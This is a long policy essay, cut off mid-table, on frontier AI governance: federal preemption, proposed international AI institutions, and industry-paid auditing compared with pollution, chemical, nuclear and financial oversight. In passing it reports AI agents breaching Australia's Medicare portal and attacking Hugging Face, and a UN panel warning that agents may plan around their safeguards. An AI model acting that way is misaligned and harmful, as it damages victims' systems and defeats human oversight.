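Congress can override state laws, and the developers' lobbyists and the White House have wanted it to do so since before a federal standard existed to replace them. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a tax bill. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes Amodei's objection that without a federal plan the ban would produce "the worst of both worlds". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

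The democratic argument for federal preemption of state AI laws is better than its critics usually admit. Frazier (2025) writes in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* that leaving AI to California subjects 300 million Americans to laws enacted without their consent. A developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Texas, so California's laws would probably affect Texans, who can't vote out California's legislators. Preemption could also reduce costs, since fifty sets of rules could require fifty sets of reports.

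Frontier safety is a weak example of the second problem, however. OpenAI wants preemption, but its blueprint describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as harmonized and built around common requirements. Companies with billions in revenue shouldn't find it very difficult to comply with three similar laws. States have also corrected their own mistakes. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one, according to aicentral's *Free to Build*.

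The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would have overridden only state laws on developing models, not those on how people and businesses use them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the software industry's trade associations supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, criticized its preemption clause. States could still have regulated uses such as hiring and lending, but they would have lost their power over training and testing, where the worst dangers arise.

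Most of the later proposals differ over what Congress must offer in exchange. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest in its framework, and only on the matters those rules covered. ARI has a neater solution, under which a developer that obeyed a federal rule would automatically satisfy any state rule on the same conduct that was no stricter. This would remove duplicate paperwork and still let New York set stricter rules than the federal government. It would not satisfy a company that wants a single national maximum, and the real disagreement is probably over whether to have one.

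### Four objections and the replies

Some opponents expect the law to arrive too late and then go out of date. Amodei presents their case fairly in his June essay, citing the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too widespread to control easily. The usual reply is to put lasting principles in the statute and let an agency revise the technical details. Even *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), a Colorado Politics opinion article that favors light regulation, recommends this. ARI would also have its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

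Delegation doesn't help until Congress passes a law. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Wiblin, but overriding a veto would take 290 and 67. He thinks narrower measures, such as rules against the theft of models, could win that many votes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards alongside the legislative effort, because laws take time. That delay is a good reason to start with voluntary arrangements, but it doesn't justify giving up on legislation.

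A second complaint is that officials don't understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it. The complaint has force because CAISI's staff is small, but Congress could pay for a larger one. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. OpenAI recommends the flexible hiring rules that the government used for its semiconductor program. Officials also have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no developer has. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, and thinks government assessments could be faster than building a private market.

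Critics also fear that the largest developers will write rules that suit themselves. HotAir argues that Anthropic's allies run the organizations that would supply the evaluators, and it quotes a complaint that the company's 10^25 threshold would cover models far smaller than today's largest. The complaint about the threshold is less serious, because Anthropic's published framework exempts companies without large revenue or research budgets, and Anthropic warned when it endorsed SB 53 that a threshold of 10^26 might leave out some powerful models. The complaint about evaluators is more serious, because so few people can do the work. ARI's plan addresses it better than Amodei's, since government examiners would do all the checking at first and some of it permanently.

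The most influential objection in Washington concerns China. David Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he predicted long queues for model approval and a handicap that China would not share. HotAir adds that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that no Chinese company would let Western auditors in.

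This objection is weak against laws like SB 53, since publishing a safety framework takes almost no time away from research. It is much stronger against a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new generation of models, which could use up most of the American lead if that lead is only a few months.

Amodei's reply is to slow China as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centers abroad and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. A larger lead would give American developers time to be careful. His domestic plan therefore depends on export controls working for years despite determined efforts to get around them. The controls may also make the third step of his September plan harder, because Beijing has little reason to coordinate with a country that is trying to hold it back. China's Foreign Ministry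 responded to his call for a slowdown by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

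## An international institution or agreement for frontier AI

American law stops at the American border. Export controls are one response, and another is to put every country's developers under common rules through an international institution or an agreement among governments. Twenty-two political leaders asked the United Nations' member states on September 21, 2026, to explore creating such an institution. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

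### Why one country's laws may not be enough

Frontier models can do harm far from where developers train them. The agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Australian officials had no say in how the company tested it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that national rules may not even protect people inside the country that makes them, because people can use AI products made abroad and the effects of an accident or attack can spread across borders. Eleven people wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

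Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Suppose a safety rule would cost the country that hosts a developer $10 billion a year in lost business and prevent an expected $30 billion a year in damage worldwide. If a quarter of that damage would fall on the host country, the rule would save it only $7.5 billion, so it would lose by adopting the rule even though the world would gain $20 billion. Fear of falling behind other countries makes the problem worse, and Ho and colleagues think that pressure may grow as AI advances.

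Countries without a leading developer could also lose access to foreign models. AMC Insights (2026), a publication hosted by Sweden's Uppsala University, points out that Europe gets its strongest AI tools for cybersecurity from a private company, under a license that a foreign government can revoke. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic showed that this could happen. And buying access gives a country like Sweden no influence over how developers train their models or how fast they proceed.

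### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the September appeal in New York as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the full text of the appeal, contains three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
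2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

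The demand for mandatory testing is oddly addressed to companies, since only a government can make testing mandatory. The signatories could require it in their own countries without waiting for the UN.

The proposed institution would have three jobs, and the Call leaves the details of all three open. Suppose its members set a threshold at models that can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. Somebody would have to notice that a model had reached it, somebody else would have to confirm the result, and the member states would then meet. The Call doesn't specify what they could decide, or whether they would meet before a developer released the model. Timing would matter a great deal, because governments can restrict a model while it is only on its developer's computers but can't recall it after thousands of people have downloaded it.

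"Enable verification" is also weaker than "verify". It could mean sending international inspectors into data centers or giving national governments a common set of tests. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices the peaceful use of nuclear technology. His comparison suggests inspectors, but a leader who wanted only common tests could sign the same text.

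Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed by the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They include Ursula von der Leyen, as president of the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Eleven of the countries are European, among them Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France signed later. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, were not on the list, and neither was Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

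The Call has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no global testing regime. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that it also contains no explicit request for a slowdown.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, calls this the wrong priority. He told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and the companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. Governments could do this sooner,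 but a hacking law applies only after somebody has broken into a computer, and it doesn't specify how a developer should test a model that might help make a biological weapon.

Some poorer countries have the opposite concern, that safety rules could keep them from getting the technology at all. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The Call partly addresses this concern by promising expertise for every region, but it offers no money. President Erdoğan of Türkiye, whose foreign minister signed the Call, wants a full UN convention on AI.

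The Call for Control sets no date for the institution it proposes, whereas the earlier *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do.

### Four institutions that governments could build

Ho and colleagues describe in more detail what an international institution could do, listing eight possible functions. Four concern the technology: researching safety, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier models, and giving more people access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computer chips. The paper groups these functions into four institutions.

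**A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would have far less research to draw on. For the IPCC report that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 countries used 14,000 papers. Governments might also push their own experts toward convenient conclusions. A commission with members from every region would have more legitimacy but might find it harder to agree on anything useful, so Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less formal panels may have to do some of its work.

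**An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would write international safety standards, help countries put them into law and perhaps check compliance. In the mildest form of checking, countries would report on themselves, for instance by registering large training runs. A stricter organization would review whether each country had adopted good rules and was enforcing them. The strictest would find and inspect large data centers. Stricter checks would give the organization more information but make governments less willing to join, since inspectors might carry secrets home to a rival.

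Ho and colleagues hoped that inspection would be practical because advanced AI needs so much computing power. Large training runs need large data centers, and only a few countries make the chips. Automated monitoring might even let inspectors check a training run without seeing the model. Inspection now looks harder than it did in 2023. If Anthropic could train most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a run worth inspecting may be smaller and easier to hide than Ho and colleagues expected.

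Monitoring built into chips could help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a treaty's inspectors would have substantially different requirements for it than a domestic regulator does.

A national regulator can order a data center to install a device and punish anyone who removes it. Inspectors under a treaty would also have to convince a rival government that nobody had tampered with the device.

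International cooperation can also be too slow. The main international bodies for technical standards usually revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries with frontier developers deal with urgent risks first and bring in the others later.

**A Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or develop advanced models and share them with countries that could not build their own. AMC Insights makes a similar case for a multinational partnership. The collaborative could also offer access only to countries that agreed to regulate AI strictly or limit its military use, as an incentive to do so. But sharing powerful models could also make misuse easier. A model good enough to defend a country's networks, for example, would probably be good at attacking them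 too.

An AI Safety Project, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and advanced models to study. It would depend on developers for access to their models. It might also draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can influence models during training.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

None of these institutions would have much effect on a country that refused to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by proposing an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. Certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

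A few governments would first agree on minimum standards. The IAIO would then examine each country's laws and how well the country enforced them. It would certify countries, not companies or models. A developer would deal only with its own national regulator, which would have to be strict enough for the country to keep its certificate.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, describe two trade rules that could be conditions of certification. A certified country would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. It would also ban exports of specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A country with lax rules would therefore lose customers and suppliers in certified countries.

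Trade penalties usually have a free-rider problem, because each country would like the others to impose them while it keeps trading. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes basic enforcement, in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade, from a strong version, in which a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. The penalties then apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

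A simple calculation shows why the founding members matter. Let E be a country's yearly profit from exporting goods that incorporate AI, s the share of that profit that comes from certified countries, and c the yearly cost of meeting the standards. Looking only at exports, the country gains by joining if

s × E > c

If E is $10 billion and c is $3 billion, the country should stay out while certified countries account for less than 30% of its export profit and join once they account for more. Each new member raises s for every country still outside, so membership could grow quickly after a slow start. The ban on chip exports would add to the pressure to join.

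If the United States stays out, the 20 countries that signed the Call at its launch would have to ban American goods that incorporate AI, which could cost them more than it cost the Americans. They have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes equipment that advanced chip factories need and already restricts its sale to China. Restricting sales to the United States would be a far bigger step. The United States might not even qualify for a certificate, because it has no federal safety law for frontier developers.

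Customs officers would also struggle to decide which goods incorporate AI. A car might contain no AI model but have brakes that engineers designed with one. The ban would be much easier to apply to direct access to a model than to everything made with its help.

Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes and expect it to need separate treatment. Harack favors starting with civilian AI because it appears to be ahead of military AI and because arms control is slow and difficult. But the same model can find software flaws for a bank or a spy agency. A government that wanted to escape the standards could move a project under military control.

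The designs would perform quite different parts of an overseer's job.

| Design | Functions it would perform | Left to national governments |
|---|---|---|
| The Call's institution | Writing standards; helping to obtain information through verification | Deciding on release; penalizing breaches |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Informing the public through published assessments | Everything else |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Writing standards; possibly obtaining information, testing and licensing | Penalizing companies |
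| Frontier AI Collaborative | None directly; access to models could reward countries that regulate | All six |
| AI Safety Project | Research that improves testing | Nearly everything |
| IAIO | Writing standards; reviewing countries' rules; penalizing countries through trade | Obtaining developers' records; testing; deciding on release; penalizing companies |

The Governance Organization comes closest to controlling releases, because Ho and colleagues include licenses among the tools for monitoring compliance. They don't say whether a country would have to obey if the organization refused a license.

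### The UN panel, the testing institutes and the summits

Governments have already built something like the Commission on Frontier AI. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 experts from all regions, and Bengio is a co-chair. The panel's first brief, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came out on September 21, 2026, the same day as the Call.

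In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that all three requirements for loss of control were present in July: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that future agents may understand their safeguards and plan around them, and that a local failure could spread across borders.

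The panel produced its brief about two months after the attack, which is fast for an international body. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treated poor corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the ordinary remedy of holding the company liable. They also call the panel opaque. Their criticism of the brief is partly fair. The experts said that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but they considered the way companies train their agents the graver concern.

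The panel can only persuade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and government institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but they can decline. Its findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that next meets in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Every government can take part in the Dialogue, including the many with no AI industry, but it can't order a developer to do anything.

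The government testing institutes have the technical staff that the UN lacks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of these institutes. The UK government said that members would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and would monitor safety incidents. But an institute can share only what it can learn in its own country. Britain's institute had no pre-release test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 to share, because Anthropic chose not to submit the model.

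The network could still help write standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that might do so.

- Like-minded countries, such as those that signed the declaration in Seoul, would be fast and expert but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. They could agree on safety thresholds.
- A group that included both the United States and China would be slower but more legitimate. It could begin with plans for responding to incidents, which build trust without requiring the two governments to share the same view of risk.
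- A group open to every country would have the most legitimacy, but it would be slow and have less expertise. Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model would suit it.

Washington and Beijing discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, which fits the second pattern.

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of AI summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that substantial risks could arise from the misuse of frontier AI or from problems in controlling it, according to the UK government. The agenda was much broader at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Norwegian government described its subject as how the world can use AI responsibly and securely (*Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial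 intelligence in Paris*). The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on AI's economic and social impact. The summits gave governments a common vocabulary and led to the network of institutes, but none produced a binding obligation.

### What AI companies and their employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. With such tools, a government could later agree to a slowdown with more confidence that other countries were keeping to it.

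Their employers made broader requests on September 23, when France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

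Sam Altman said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted accountable governments to develop standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted governments to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, agree on how to test models, improve evaluation and verification, and tell one another about serious safety incidents.

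Bengio went further than Altman and Amodei and called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A license would let someone outside the company decide whether a model is released. Neither executive asked the Council for this, although Amodei supports such a power in American law.

Although Hugging Face had been the victim of the July attack, its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Council that he thought unequal access to AI was more dangerous than powerful AI itself. Attackers could have better models than defenders, and rich countries better models than poor ones. An international regime that restricted the strongest models would have to address this objection, since the restrictions could leave defenders worse off.

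The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.

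Trump argues that the United States is ahead and would be foolish to let others slow it down. He told the General Assembly that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins", according to Global Dispatches' *Some Quick Thoughts on Trump’s UN Speech and UNGA Thus Far*. Stubb had said the opposite at an event the day before: "It doesn't matter who 'wins.' We are all screwed." If Stubb is right about the danger, the United States would benefit from common limits even while it leads, provided it could check whether China was observing them.

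Willing governments can still form smaller groups while the Council is blocked. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may find it harder to bring in others later. The Call's signatories could face that problem with both the United States and China.

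## Whether a body paid by the companies can judge them

Even an international institution would need someone to examine each developer, and under most of the American proposals the developers would pay for this. Other industries have paid their own examiners for decades. Some of those examiners invented their findings, while others run tougher inspections than the government does.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

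The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists changed how factories got their pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that a court set up in 1996. Each highly polluting plant had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

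The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the system had some safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying only 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

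The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
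- In the second year, accuracy earned a bonus. The auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants still under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect it. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

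The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the terms of the job evidently mattered more than the auditor's character. This is encouraging for AI, because too few people can audit a frontier developer for a regulator to simply replace its auditors with more honest ones.

Honest audits also led to cleaner plants. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Plants responded to accurate reports when they had reason to fear the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

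The economists introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. A reputation for leniency would still win clients if plants chose their auditors, and an auditor whose work nobody checked could keep the higher fee and carry on inventing numbers. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

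Back-checks suit pollution because two teams can measure the same chimney. Similarly, if an AI developer keeps an exact copy of a model, a second team can repeat some tests, such as one of how often the model helps users make a pathogen. A judgment about whether a company's safety team is independent enough is harder to check this way, because two honest auditors could disagree. A regulator could still test the auditors by planting a flaw, such as a disabled monitor, and seeing whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for contracts of this kind.

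### Responsible Care

American chemical companies tried self-regulation without auditors. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and workers' safety. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone on those grounds.

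King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic releases that federal law requires companies to report, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount predicted from its size and line of business, so that large plants weren't rated worse just for their size.

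Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and King and Lenox found no evidence that the program helped them catch up. In their simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up. Emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that owed nothing to the program.

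King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care made careful and careless companies look alike, which took some of the pressure off the careless ones. Their evidence is limited because it covers toxic releases but not accidents, and because members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies did. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster, viewed the program more favorably. It cited research that credits the program's success to executives of leading companies, who pressed laggards to adopt the codes. Both accounts could be right, because a company can adopt a management practice without polluting any less.

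By 2002 the chemical industry had strengthened the program by adding a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King, one of the two researchers, came to think that self-regulation can work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that effective programs rely on pressure from activist groups or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of compliance.

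Under the Accord, as in the early years of Responsible Care, each company writes its own standards. The Accord improves on Responsible Care by requiring an external auditor from the start. But outsiders could judge the chemical companies because federal law made them all publish the same kind of data. Frontier developers have no duty to publish comparable safety figures, so nobody could yet run King and Lenox's test on the Accord's signers.

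### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest case for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that spring, and fund through dues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write, gives INPO's budget as about $110 million a year, which is eleven times CAISI's. In 2011, the oil spill commission described an INPO board made up mainly of the industry's own chief executives. On paper, INPO is less independent than the body Hassabis proposes.

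INPO's inspections are severe all the same. When the commission studied them, about 20 people examined each site every two years. A full inspection took five or six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. About a third of the team were permanent staff and a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. The rest were experts borrowed for that one inspection, and they could not come from the company under review. INPO has since added continuous monitoring and sends smaller teams to some of the stronger plants.

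INPO grades every plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurance company also sees the grades and charges the best plants less. An operator that left INPO would have to convince the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, which none had ever tried.

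INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response was inadequate, and INPO kept pressing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered a shutdown. The owner then submitted a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism helped remove the managers, but the government closed the plant, and the whole process took more than three years even with both organizations involved.

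By 2011, the industry's rate of radiation accidents was a sixth of its level in the 1980s, and automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every operator belonged to it, so there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat, and the government regulated the same plants throughout. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

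INPO may be strong because an accident at one plant costs all the operators money. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that the Price-Anderson Act had in effect made the operators insure one another, and that Three Mile Island made them notice. The Act was in force long before the 1979 accident, so shared liability wasn't enough to produce INPO without a frightening accident. Public fear also threatened every operator's business, and its effect is hard to separate from that of liability.

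INPO is largely unaccountable to the public. Its inspection reports are confidential, although the insurer receives copies and the NRC receives some of the plants' operating data. Secrecy may make operators more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a plant deserves a good grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigor and that the industry's funding could compromise INPO's impartiality.

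INPO was also never meant to replace the regulator. In 1991, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. That balance may now be changing, as Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because Nieh considers the industry's safety culture so strong. New reactor companies, meanwhile, are hesitating to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot program for advanced reactors belongs to INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small commercial reactors. A voluntary body may find it hard to recruit newcomers while the government's rules are unsettled.

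AI developers have less reason to trust one another than nuclear operators did. Regulation limited competition between power companies, so one company's engineer could inspect another's reactor without learning much that would help their own company win customers. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn how to train a better model. The oil spill commission saw a similar problem for oil companies, which use more varied technology than nuclear operators and guard it more closely. A two-year inspection cycle is also less suited to AI models, which change every few weeks, than to reactors, which stay in place for decades, and would be far too slow.

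The developers are somewhat exposed to one another's accidents, but they have no common insurer, and an accident at one company could send its customers to the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, but each company may still hope the others will do the hard work.

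### Credit ratings and FINRA

Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Some of those ratings were honest mistakes about house prices, so the downgrades alone don't show that the fees corrupted anyone.

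Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that a credit rating agency's interest in winning business can distort its ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

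Credit ratings are a worrying precedent for AI because the conditions are so similar. A few firms with long-standing reputations judged complicated products for a small number of very large clients, and nobody could be sure a rating was wrong until the 2008 financial crisis. The rating agencies had strong reputations to protect, which weakens the argument that the same incentive will keep private AI auditors reliable.

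The government's own oversight of the investment banks was no better. In 2004, the SEC started a voluntary program that left the most important part of the work, assessing the risks of large investment banks, to the banks themselves. The oil spill commission recounts that the SEC's chairman ended the program four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".

FINRA avoids the worst of these problems. A broker can't choose its examiner or move to a more lenient one, and the SEC supervises FINRA's work. Its record is still mixed. Bernard Madoff owned a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor examined for years while he ran an enormous investment fraud from the same firm. In 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board reported that examiners had missed opportunities to look into Madoff and had received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars' worth of fraudulent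 certificates of deposit. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite detailed complaints, so government supervision of a private body doesn't guarantee that serious violations will be caught.

FINRA missed Madoff's fraud partly because it had authority over his brokerage but not over his investment advice, where the fraud took place. The body Hassabis proposes would similarly lack authority over models that companies use only internally.

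FINRA is also less strict with individuals than its power to expel them suggests. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied its public database of financial advisers and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were back in the industry within a year. Researchers could discover this only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, and in that respect it is more accountable than INPO.

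### Who chooses, who checks and who can punish

These cases suggest that industry funding is less of a problem than letting a company choose its own examiner. INPO and FINRA are both funded by their industries, but they can criticize a company without losing its business, which the old Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies could not do.

| Case | Who chose the examiner | Who paid | Who checked the examiner's work | What happened |
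|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
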